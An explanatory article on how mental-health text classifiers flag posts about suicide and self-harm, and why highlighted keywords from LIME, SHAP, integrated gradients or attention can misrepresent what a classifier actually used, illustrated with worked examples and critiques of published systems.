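# Keyword-driven explanations in mental-health text classifiers

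## What does a mental-health text classifier do, and what is a highlighted word meant to show?

A mental-health text classifier assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as "suicidal" or "not suicidal", and gives a score for how well the text fits. Platforms, chatbot companies and hospitals use classifiers to pick out the texts that need attention from far more than anyone could read. Often a reviewer, who may be a moderator, counsellor, clinician or school official, then decides what to do about each flagged text. Many classifiers come with a display that highlights the words that raised the score most, to show the reviewer why the text was flagged. The highlighted words are frequently the violent or profane ones, and a reviewer may take them as proof that the system understood the post.

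### What the classifier reads

Most research uses public posts. Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2026) surveyed the field in *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media* and found that over 80% of the studies used data from Reddit and X, largely because it is fairly easy to access.

Chatbot companies run classifiers over live conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its own as a small AI model that scans active chats for possible suicidal thinking and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When the model flags a chat, a banner with helplines appears. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, based on figures from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot.

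Clinical notes differ from both because the patient did not write them. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,759 hospital notes. A single trained annotator had marked them for suicide attempts and suicidal thinking, and a physician independently reviewed 2.6% of them. The notes contain what clinicians chose to document, a mix of the patient's account, the clinician's own observations, older records and the hospital's habits of managing risk. Of the passages marked as showing present suicidal thinking, 27.8% contained wording about the past. A classifier trained on such notes learns to reproduce an annotator's judgement of what a clinician wrote about the patient.

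Length and tone also vary with the setting. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 10,003 test messages, mostly from Singaporean sources, in which distress is indirect. The forum posts are typically two to four paragraphs long. The opening messages to a support chatbot are brief and sometimes guarded, and the search queries are brief and direct.

### What comes out

The classifier outputs a label and a score. It might give a post a score of 0.93 for "suicidal", for example. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and posts that score above it go to a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also sends the reviewer more false alarms.

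Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with macro-F1, a number from 0 to 1. For each category, precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the categories, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

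*A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues, 2025) shows why the average matters. Its best classifier sorted social media posts into ten categories and labelled 92% of the test posts correctly. But 5,106 of the 6,000 test posts belonged to just two categories, "suicide" and "non-suicide", and only 20 belonged to "personality disorder". For that category, the classifier had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.21, giving an F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.96 for "suicide". The macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.76.

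Neither figure shows how the classifier reached its answers. Ajayi and colleagues also trained a much simpler model that used only weighted counts of single words and two-word phrases. It still reached an F1 of 0.87 for suicide, which suggests that counting words can be enough to perform well on data of this kind.

### Screening and diagnosis

A flag is a screening result, not a diagnosis. HealthKnowledge's public-health teaching page *Differences between screening and diagnostic tests and case finding* defines a screening test as one used to look for early disease or risk factors in large numbers of apparently healthy people, and a diagnostic test as one used to establish whether the disease is present, as a basis for treatment. Diagnosing a mental disorder usually takes a face-to-face interview, often with a standard questionnaire.

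In its *Final Recommendation Statement* on depression, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, recommends screening adults and says that those who screen positive need further evaluation for diagnosis. The panel found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening adults for suicide risk.

Even a very accurate screen produces many false alarms when true cases are rare. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, reports an audit in which a language model checked 20,000 of Ash's conversations for suicidal thinking and self-harm. Clinicians then made blinded judgements on a random sample of 600 and found six real cases. The model had flagged all six, but also five of the 594 harmless conversations, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. Six cases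 are too few to estimate the miss rate with any confidence.

Some systems automate the second look. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes one in which a language model labels each note "yes", "no" or "unsure" and the unsure notes are kept for the next stage. In that stage, the model picks out keywords as a preliminary step, then assesses whether the note describes an act on the body, whether there was an injury, when it happened and whether it was intentional, before giving a final judgement.

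### Two posts

Two invented posts will serve as examples throughout.

> This fucking commute is killing me. Ninety minutes and no seat. Getting pizza tonight to make up for it.

> Dropped Biscuit at my sister's with his bed and all his toys. He likes it there. Everyone will manage fine without me.

The commute post contains swearing and a violent verb, but its writer is annoyed and hungry. Tan and colleagues use a similar sentence, "Work is killing me today", as their example of a benign message.

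The pet post contains no violent or profane word. But *Warning Signs of Suicide*, a list from the US National Institute of Mental Health, includes giving away important items, saying goodbye and talking about being a burden to others. The mention of Biscuit and the last sentence come close to two of those signs. Someone about to start a job abroad could write the same three sentences, so the post alone doesn't settle whether the writer is at risk, and a person should ask. The practitioners who advised Tan and colleagues took the same view of uncertain messages in general, and stressed asking follow-up questions.

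Experts also disagree about single messages. Tan and colleagues had three clinicians label the same 30 cases for the writer's intent, the purpose of the message and the best response. On average, two clinicians agreed on only a little over half of the labels that either had used. Three peer-support workers agreed slightly less. So flagging the pet post is appropriate for a screening classifier, even if the writer is giving up the pet because of the move to Lisbon.

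### From score to coloured word

Software first splits a post into the tokens that the model reads, each a word or part of a word. An attribution is a number that represents one token's share of the classifier's score. Some methods calculate attributions by removing words and recording how the score changes, and others trace the score back through the model's internal calculations. Suppose a classifier gives the commute post 0.81 for "suicidal". The attributions might be +0.34 for "killing", +0.15 for the swear word, −0.06 for "commute" and close to zero for the rest. Highlighting colours the tokens with the largest attributions, so the reviewer would see "killing" and the swear word in red and perhaps "commute" in pale blue.

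*Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual account of highlighting, in which red words push the score towards "suicidal", blue words push it away, and a mental-health professional can then check the classifier's reasoning against clinical expertise. The researchers report that on test posts their classifier focused on clinically relevant signs such as expressions of hopelessness and references to self-harm.

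That check is weaker than it sounds, because a program that only looked words up in a list of alarming terms would highlight many of the same words. The check can also miss the pet post. If the classifier gives that post a low score, it never reaches a reviewer, so nobody can notice that none of its words were highlighted.

### An early attempt: *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*

The idea that a crisis detector's flags should come with explanations goes back at least to *Detecting and Explaining Crisis* (Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman, 2017). The researchers worked with Koko, an anonymous peer-support network that people reached through messaging apps. Crowdworkers had labelled about 106,000 Koko posts as crisis or not crisis, with crisis covering suicide, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders. Roughly a fifth were labelled crisis. The researchers argued that a flag alone was of limited use,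 because someone close to suicide needs a different response from someone considering an eating disorder, and because a human responder could sift posts faster with the relevant part marked.

The study compared a baseline, logistic regression, with recurrent neural networks. Logistic regression learns one fixed weight per word and adds the weights up, while recurrent networks process a post word by word and carry information forward. On 1,242 test posts, the baseline reached an F1 of 0.66 for the crisis class and the best network reached 0.80. A version with attention, a layer that weights each word before the network combines them, reached 0.76.

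To explain why a post was flagged, the researchers first picked a few "seed" words using the largest weights in the logistic model, the most attention, or LIME, a method that deletes words at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. A fixed procedure then found the sentence with the most seeds and cut out a grammatical phrase around the most central seed. The researchers compared these phrases with those people had marked in the test set's 200 crisis posts. Measured by F1 on shared words, the phrases from LIME applied to the neural network scored 0.54, those from attention 0.41, and those from the logistic weights 0.40.

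Those scores measure whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it matches what a human expert would give. The comparison with human phrases could not test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier used. The logistic model and the attention network scored almost the same on explanations, although one was clearly the better detector.

The attention maps raise the same difficulty. At first, nearly all the attention fell on a single token per post. The researchers added a penalty to spread it out and chose the penalty's strength by human evaluation, so the maps' appearance depended partly on what people found readable. Even then, one of the two maps they printed had almost all its colour on the word "suicide". They took this as "a reassuring signal that the model is using reasonable features". It may have been, but a network that had learned little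 beyond that word would have produced the same map.

Since then, the classifiers have changed more than the word highlights. Transformers, which are networks built around attention, replaced recurrent networks, and researchers trained versions such as MentalBERT on Reddit's mental-health forums. As researchers grew more doubtful that attention could serve as an explanation, LIME and SHAP came into wide use. SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Ajayi and colleagues' prototype dashboard for moderators shows red SHAP highlights beside a paragraph written by a language model to explain the flag. Coloured words were the standard display by the time of *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that looks for psychosis risk in clinical interviews. Its developers set out to improve on them with sentence summaries and short narratives designed in consultation with clinicians.

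### Four readings of a lone keyword

A surface cue is a word or pattern that correlates with a label in the data, regardless of what the text means. For example, "killing" is a surface cue if it appears more often in posts labelled suicidal than in other posts. A shortcut is a surface cue that a trained classifier relies on instead of the meaning it was supposed to detect.

Suppose a classifier flags a post and the only highlighted word is a violent one. Four different situations can produce this result, and they need different fixes, from retraining the classifier to changing the display. The following sections describe how to tell them apart.

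If the classifier relies on the keyword, it flags the commute post because of "killing", would do the same for a post about a killing joke, and misses the pet post. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) describes a related risk with whole topics, because depression or hopelessness appears so often in the suicidal class that a classifier may treat it as sufficient for that label and ignore the broader context. When a classifier relies on a keyword or topic in this way, a highlight that shows it is accurate, and the fault is in the classifier. Ibrahimov and colleagues object that the LIME and SHAP highlights in some studies mark statistically important features and miss deeper meaning. But one of the classifiers they criticise worked from weighted word counts, so it did not use any deeper meaning that the highlights could have shown.

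The classifier may also have used context that the highlight cannot show. The post "Nobody would notice if I died" is alarming because of what the words mean together, and a classifier may well respond to the combination. A display with one number per token has to divide that joint effect among the words, and most of the colour can end up on "died". A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the classifier had only matched a keyword.

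Sometimes the keyword is the evidence. In one Koko post, the writer complains of loneliness and then says he wants to kill himself. The human annotator and all the methods that Kshirsagar and colleagues tried picked out that phrase. Another post describes demanding parents, depression and anxiety, and ends with the single word "Suicide". The human explanation was just that word, so highlighting it would be right, and a wider highlight would add little.

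A highlight may also be unrelated to what the classifier did. Attention weights are often criticised for this. Ibrahimov and colleagues note that they can be unstable and sensitive to outliers, and may show where a model focuses without showing what caused its output. They also carry no sign, so a word that lowered the score can be highlighted as strongly as one that raised it. In the commute post, "killing" could be highlighted even though the classifier had correctly discounted it, and a reviewer who trusted the highlight would wrongly conclude that the classifier had made a mistake.

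## How do highlighting methods turn a whole post into a few marked words?

Highlighting methods usually calculate the attributions behind their highlights after the classifier has scored the post. Much of the published work on mental-health text uses LIME, SHAP or attention weights, and integrated gradients is an alternative for neural networks.

In depression research, SHAP is much more common than LIME. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinical Depression*, and found that 70% used SHAP, 15% used LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. Many of these studies didn't analyze text. Health records supplied the data in 45% of them, surveys in 30% and recordings of brain activity in 15%, so the methods often scored clinical variables, such as the severity of insomnia, rather than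 words. The review also covered only four families of algorithm, none of them transformers. For social media posts, Ibrahimov and colleagues name six studies that used LIME and SHAP, and describe others that displayed attention weights, in one case for whole tweets as well as for words.

### LIME: delete words and fit a sum

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a single post, the procedure is:

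1. List the distinct words in the post.
2. Make thousands of variants, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record its score.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, so that a variant missing two words counts for more than one missing ten.
5. Find the weighted sum of words that comes closest to the recorded scores.

The sum has the form g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where each z is 1 if the word is in the variant and 0 if it has been removed. LIME fits the w values by minimizing the squared gaps between g and the classifier's scores, giving more weight to variants closer to the original post. Each word's w is its attribution. One variant of the commute post might read "This commute is killing. minutes and seat. pizza to make for it." If variants with "killing" score well above variants without it, regardless of which other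 words are missing, "killing" gets a large attribution.

LIME removes words from a post by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces every occurrence of a word with a token for unknown words. The resulting texts barely resemble writing. *Black box text classifiers*, a documentation page for the explanation library ELI5, shows one that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The library generates 5,000 such texts by default. The attributions depend on how the classifier scores these texts, even though a classifier trained on whole posts had nothing like them in its training data.

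LIME works well on classifiers that only add up a score for each word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that if a classifier gives each word a fixed weight, LIME recovers that weight multiplied by the word's value in the text, apart from a constant factor and small errors. If a classifier responds to combinations of words, there may be no sum of individual word scores that approximates it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user.

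LIME's best-known text example concerns a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME marked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Relying on "Posting" was easy to recognize as a fault because the word has nothing to do with atheism. A similar fault would be much harder to spot in a suicide classifier that relied on "killing", because that word is related to suicide.

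### SHAP: average over every combination

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to classifiers in general. For text, the tokens are the players and the score is the winnings. The attribution of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

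where the sum runs over every group S that can be made from the other tokens, including the empty group. The parts are as follows:

- n is the number of tokens in the post, and |S| is the number in the group.
- v(S) is the classifier's score when only the tokens in S are present.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in score when token i joins the group.
- The fraction with the factorials is the weight of that change. If the tokens arrived one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrived before i.

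With two tokens, the formula takes the plain average of two changes, one with the other token absent and one with it present. With three tokens, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single token and 1/3 for the pair.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one number, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the post's score minus the score of an empty text. An absent input must get zero. If the classifier changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, that input's number must not fall. LIME's usual weighting of the post's variants does not guarantee the first or third condition.

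Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every possible group of tokens, or 2ⁿ scores for a post of n tokens. A 30-token post would need more than a billion, so software estimates the values from a sample of the groups. One method, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with a different rule for weighting the variants of the post.

In theory, v(S) is the classifier's average score over all the ways to fill in the missing tokens. In practice, the SHAP library puts the model's mask token in each gap, or an ellipsis if the model has none, and scores that single text. Many transformers were trained to predict masked words. Such a model may still infer "killing" from the gap in "This commute is … me", so masking the word may not remove its whole effect.

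Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and ask researchers to report these assumptions alongside the highlights. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) also note in *Towards Transparent AI* that it is unclear how to choose the right replacement for a removed word.

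### Integrated gradients: fade the words in

Neural networks represent each token as a list of numbers, so software can change a token gradually instead of deleting it. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Gradients measured on the complete post can understate a word's importance. If "killing" has already raised the score to its maximum, changing the word slightly barely affects the score, so its gradient is close to zero.

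Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by starting from a neutral baseline and moving to the real post in small steps, collecting gradients on the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the set of numbers that represent the post, x′ is the baseline, F is the classifier's score, and α is the fraction of the way from baseline to post. The integral is the average gradient along the path. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its list, and the attributions of all the tokens add up to the post's score minus the baseline's.

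For text, the baseline can use a list of zeros in place of each token to stand for a missing word. Neither the zeros nor the points along the path represent real text. The method takes little compute, at 20 to 300 runs of the network per post.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with SHAP on simple functions. Suppose a score is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change in the score to the first input, while Shapley values credit half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who prefer their own method, integrated gradients, for other reasons, call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

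### Attention weights: read off the mixing proportions

The weights in an attention layer add up to 1, and the network uses them to average its internal representations of the tokens. Displaying the weights takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates them.

Attention highlighting doesn't remove words or compare scores. The weight on "killing" is the share of that token's representation in the mix, not its effect on the score. By then, the representation may also contain information from "commute" and "me". Transformers have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, so a developer also has to pick a set or average them.

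Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

### From numbers to colours

Before colouring any words, the software must determine how many of the largest attributions to show. LIME keeps a fixed number of words. DIANNA, a library that includes LIME, keeps ten by default.

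A cut-off on how many words are highlighted can leave out the words that give a keyword its meaning. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares several methods on a negative film review, colouring only the top 10% of tokens. One method coloured the whole of the decisive phrase, "very little positive", but the others tended to colour "positive" or a word near it. When only "positive" is coloured, a reader sees a word of praise marked as the reason for a negative verdict.

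A cut-off also hides evidence that is spread thinly. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text 0.10 and the pet post 0.76, with each of the post's 22 words adding 0.03. If the display is limited to two words, the choice of words is arbitrary, and they account for 0.06 of the 0.66 rise. If the software also scales its colours to the strongest word in each post, those two words will be as red as a word worth 0.50 that is the strongest in another post.

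Software also has to put split words back together. A model may process "Biscuit" as "Bis" and "cuit", with an attribution for each. A display would typically add the two attributions and colour the whole word. If it applies the cut-off before adding, a word made of several weak fragments can go unmarked even though its total is above the cut-off.

SHAP's *text plot*, the library's standard display for text, joins neighbouring tokens that have strong combined effects. It also joins words that the software hasn't tested separately, often to save runs of the classifier. A joined phrase therefore doesn't always mean that the words have a strong combined effect. In the documentation's example, a favourable review of a Mel Brooks film, the highest-scoring word is "But", which expresses no praise itself. Its score probably reflects the turn from criticism to praise that it introduces.

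### Two classifiers with the same highlights

Two imaginary classifiers respond only to the words "killing" and "myself". The first, the phrase classifier, responds mainly to the two words together. The second, the points classifier, adds 0.5 to its score for "killing" and 0.3 for "myself", wherever they appear.

| Words present | Phrase classifier | Points classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
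| "killing" only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "myself" only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the phrase classifier, adding "killing" to an empty text raises the score by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and adding it to "myself" raises it by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average is 0.5, which is the Shapley value of "killing". Adding "myself" to an empty text changes nothing, and adding it to "killing" raises the score by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the Shapley value of "myself" is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full text and the empty text.

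For the points classifier, "killing" adds 0.5 in both cases and "myself" adds 0.3 in both cases. The Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.3, and the highlights are identical.

The classifiers nevertheless behave differently. The commute post contains "killing" but not "myself", so the phrase classifier gives it 0.3 and the points classifier gives it 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only the points classifier sends the annoyed commuter's post to a reviewer.

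This happens because SHAP divides the words' joint effect between them. In the phrase classifier, "killing" alone adds 0.2 to the score, "myself" alone adds nothing, and combining them adds a further 0.6. SHAP gives each word half of that 0.6, so readers can't distinguish the joint effect from the words' separate effects. One number per word therefore cannot show whether the classifier used context.

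Other methods can produce the same highlights. If the phrase classifier's score is 0.1 + 0.2k + 0.6km, where k and m rise together from 0 to 1 as the two words fade in, integrated gradients also gives 0.5 and 0.3. LIME does too if it weights all four texts equally, but its sum is then off by 0.15 on each of the phrase classifier's scores, while it fits the points classifier exactly. Showing how well the sum fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, would let a reviewer see that the phrase classifier's highlights leave something out.

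### The same problem with "not"

Negation produces the same ambiguity. Suppose a classifier scores an empty text 0.3, "suicidal" 0.9, "not" 0.3 and "not suicidal" 0.3. It has handled the negation correctly, since "not" lowers the score only when "suicidal" is present. The Shapley value of "suicidal" is the average of its effect without "not" (0.6) and with it (0), or +0.3. The value of "not" is the average of its effect without "suicidal" (0) and with it (−0.6), or −0.3.

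A points classifier that adds 0.3 for "suicidal" and subtracts 0.3 for "not" gets the same values as the other classifier. Both displays show "suicidal" in red and "not" in blue, so both classifiers appear to understand negation. But for the post "Not coming back after Friday", the points classifier still subtracts 0.3 for "not", which lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.0, while the other classifier leaves it at 0.3.

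*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the film-review example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, so the highlighting marks "fails" as praise.

### Scoring pairs and phrases

An interaction score measures what words do together beyond what they do separately. For two words a and b with no others present, it is

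v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For "killing" and "myself", the phrase classifier gets 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the points classifier gets 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0. For "not" and "suicidal", the classifier that handles negation gets −0.6 and the other gets 0. These scores distinguish classifiers that the highlights could not. In a longer post, a Shapley-style interaction index averages this quantity over groups of the other words.

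*Faith-Shap* (2022) lists scores for both single words and pairs. In one review, the writer says they rented a film and got a headache instead. The word "instead" scores −0.321, "headache" −0.205 and the pair +0.252. Together the two words lower the score by 0.274, much less than the 0.526 total of their separate effects, so they are partly redundant. Single-word highlights could not reveal this.

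Phrase-level attribution instead gives one score to a stretch of words. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) argues that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. For example, "killing myself" raises the score by 0.8 in both classifiers, and the Shapley values of its words also add up to 0.8 in both. To reveal the difference between the classifiers, a display has to show the phrase's effect beside each word's effect on its own, which is 0.2 and 0 for the phrase classifier and 0.5 and 0.3 for the points classifier.

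A method that highlights phrases also has to find them. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) builds them from measured interactions, without relying on a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Many phrase methods join only neighbouring words, and *PE* (2024) warns that they can lose links between distant parts of a text. In the pet post, "all his toys" and "without me" are in different sentences, and the worrying reading depends on taking them together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes highlights that link pairs of tokens or longer spans, which could mark such a connection.

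### What the extra detail costs

A 100-word post has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 groups of three. An exact analysis of all interactions in a post of n words needs 2ⁿ masked texts, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out. The paper recommends treating uninformative words as fixed background and merging related words into phrases. Reducing a post to ten phrases would cut the number of texts to 1,024, but it would hide interactions within a phrase. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) instead uses integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words, then studies interactions only among those. This selection could miss a word that matters only in combination with others.

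Kang and colleagues report that earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that a few interactions account for most of the score, and it can fail when that assumption is wrong. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. Their successor method needs about a tenth as many, relying on the finding that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. Across four datasets, it reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than a sum with one number per input.

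At that rate, a 100-word post would take about 2,000 runs, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME software commonly uses by default. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also describes interaction-based explanations as increasingly feasible for large models. Computing time is therefore a weaker reason than before to show reviewers only single words. Displaying the interactions is harder, because a list of interacting word groups takes longer to read than a few coloured words. Kang and colleagues say better visualizations are still needed.

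## What do published systems highlight?

Developers usually illustrate their highlights with a few posts or a list of top words, and many treat these as evidence that the classifier responds to meaning. The Social Media Screener, a dashboard Ajayi and colleagues built for moderators, is a clear example because they published the data, the errors and five explained posts.

### The Social Media Screener

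Ajayi and colleagues used ten categories: anxiety, stress, bipolar disorder, personality disorder, four types of bullying (over age, ethnicity, gender or religion), "suicide" and "non-suicide". All the data came from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The bullying posts were tweets, and most of the others came from Reddit. The suicide data came from forums about suicide and depression, and the non-suicidal posts came from a forum for teenagers.

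The "suicide" and "non-suicide" categories each had about 116,000 posts, and personality disorder had 1,077. For training, the researchers cut the large categories to 2,400 posts each and filled out the small ones with altered copies of existing posts. They left the test set unbalanced. MentalBERT was the best classifier. It was right about 99% of the posts it flagged as suicidal, and it caught 94% of the 2,557 suicidal posts, missing about 150.

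In the main illustration of the Screener, the words in red include "help me kill", "myself" and "tired of". A language model writes the accompanying explanation from the SHAP results and may add to them. The screen also shows a warning that the result is not a diagnosis, and a panel where the moderator must confirm, dismiss or recategorize the flag.

### Five explained posts

The researchers printed five posts with the Screener's output. The last column gives the reasons that their captions report.

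| Post | Label in the data | Classifier's label | Confidence | Reasons in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer wants to die "just to spite my father" | Bipolar disorder | Suicidal | 1.000 | Strong self-harm intent |
| A parent describes a daughter's trouble with bullies | Age-based bullying | Age-based bullying | 1.000 | "bullied", "jumped" |
| The writer, nearly eleven months clean, wants to self-harm | Suicidal | Suicidal | 0.999 | Explicit self-harm language |
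| The writer asks whether others write stories | Not suicidal | Not suicidal | 0.444 | No signs of self-harm, creative discussion |
| The writer has lost close friends and "might do this" | Suicidal | Suicidal | 0.996 | "lost", "few people", "care about me" |

Flagging the first post counts as an error because its label was bipolar disorder, but a moderator would want to see it. The bipolar posts came from forums about that condition, so the label records where the writer posted and doesn't measure suicide risk. Ajayi and colleagues take the case as a sign that the classifier can detect dangerous language alongside another condition, and they attribute the error to allowing only one label per post. That is a fair defence of the flag but weak evidence of understanding, because the writer states outright a wish to die by suicide, and a search for the phrase used would have found the post.

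The researchers also list the ten most characteristic words of each category, using TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. For age-based bullying, the first five are "school", "high", "bullied", "bully" and "girls". The parent's post about bullying contains four of these, including "high", but only because some girls attacked the daughter on the high street. The post isn't an act of bullying, and the part the researchers print doesn't suggest that the daughter's age was the motive or that any of it happened online. The classifier nevertheless assigned it to age-based bullying with certainty, and this counts as correct because it matches the label in the data.

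With ten categories, a label can win with less than half the total score, as "not suicidal" did for the post about writing stories. In its explanation, the language model wrote that the post had no signs of self-harm. SHAP assigns values only to words that are present, so the language model inferred this itself from the material it received.

The last post is the best evidence that the classifier can work without violent or profane words. Ajayi and colleagues describe the words in the caption as nuanced signs of isolation and hopelessness. They may be right, but words of loss and loneliness can be surface cues like "killing", since people often write about isolation on a suicide forum. "People" is one of the ten characteristic words of the suicide category. The caption also leaves out "might do this", the words that make the post alarming as well as sad. One way to check would be to give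 the classifier a harmless post with similar wording, such as "Lost my closest friends in the crowd, and very few people had any signal", but the researchers report no such check.

### What the errors can show

Ajayi and colleagues conclude from the classifier's mistakes that it learned "true semantic relationships" and did not rely on signs of which platform a post came from. It put only 123 of 5,311 mental-health posts (2.3%) in a bullying category, and only 10 of 689 bullying posts (1.5%) in a mental-health category. When it made errors, it tended to confuse related conditions, such as anxiety and stress.

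The pattern is consistent with that idea. The bullying posts came from Twitter and most of the others from Reddit, so a classifier that recognized only the platform would also have separated the two groups, as would one that relied on keywords. The researchers' own analysis found that the bullying and mental-health categories shared little vocabulary. Slurs, swear words and the names of religions are prominent in the bullying lists and absent from the others.

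Confusion between anxiety and stress doesn't show whether a classifier does more than count words. The two categories share eight of their ten most characteristic words, including "feel", "know" and "really", so a program that only counted words would confuse them too. Nearly half of the 5,311 posts counted as mental-health posts are the 2,549 non-suicidal ones, which came from the teenagers' forum and had no mental-health label.

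The researchers' simple word-counting model is a better comparison. Its F1 for suicide is 0.87, against MentalBERT's 0.96, and the gap is narrower for bullying over age (0.89 against 0.95) and religion (0.93 against 0.96). Most of the performance is therefore possible without much context. MentalBERT identified 94% of the suicidal posts and the simple model 82%, a difference of about 300 posts in the test set. If MentalBERT uses context, those posts are the place to look for evidence of it. The difference could also come from MentalBERT's wider vocabulary of surface cues, since the simple model kept only 5,000 words and phrases.

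Other researchers draw more modest conclusions from similar data. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* describes a classifier for nine categories, trained on posts from Kaggle and Reddit. It warns that high accuracy on such labels shows that a model can separate the language of different communities, not that it can identify psychiatric disorders. Sanchez Rodriguez, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mental health discourse on Reddit with transformers and explainability*, call their models "subreddit-alignment classifiers", meaning that they judge how well a post fits a forum. In *Mental Health on Reddit*, apparently an earlier version of that work, BERT and MentalBERT sorted posts from forums about four conditions with an average accuracy of 82%, and LIME identified the wording behind the predictions. When a classifier matches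 posts to forums, a highlighted word is evidence of how people write on a forum, and only indirectly of their health.

Ajayi and colleagues did not test the dashboard itself. They propose a future study with trained moderators to measure whether the explanations improve decisions, speed and trust.

### Violent words and a swear word

A swear word ranks high in the results of Islam, Fields and Madiraju (2025), in *multiMentalRoBERTa*. Their classifier distinguishes suicidal posts from posts about depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and stress, and from neutral ones. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 with all six categories and 0.87 without stress. The labels for suicide and much of the depression data came from forum membership. The researchers used a form of integrated gradients to find which words pushed posts towards or away from the suicidal category, and listed the top five "meaningful" words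 for each kind of result:

| Result | Words pushing towards "suicidal" include | Words pushing away include |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal post, correctly flagged | "suicide", "kill", "death", "fucking" | "goodbye", "family", "problems" |
| Depression post, wrongly flagged | "suicidal", "killing", "hotline" | "embarrassing", "care", "excited" |
| Suicidal post, missed | "dead", "therapist", "thought" | "school", "better", "broke" |

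The commute post contains "fucking" from the first row and "killing" from the second. The same kinds of words appear in both correct flags and false alarms, so a reviewer couldn't tell the two apart by the red words alone. The researchers acknowledge that talk about suicide can trigger a flag when the writer isn't suicidal. The key phrases they extracted from the false alarms include "help suicidal friends".

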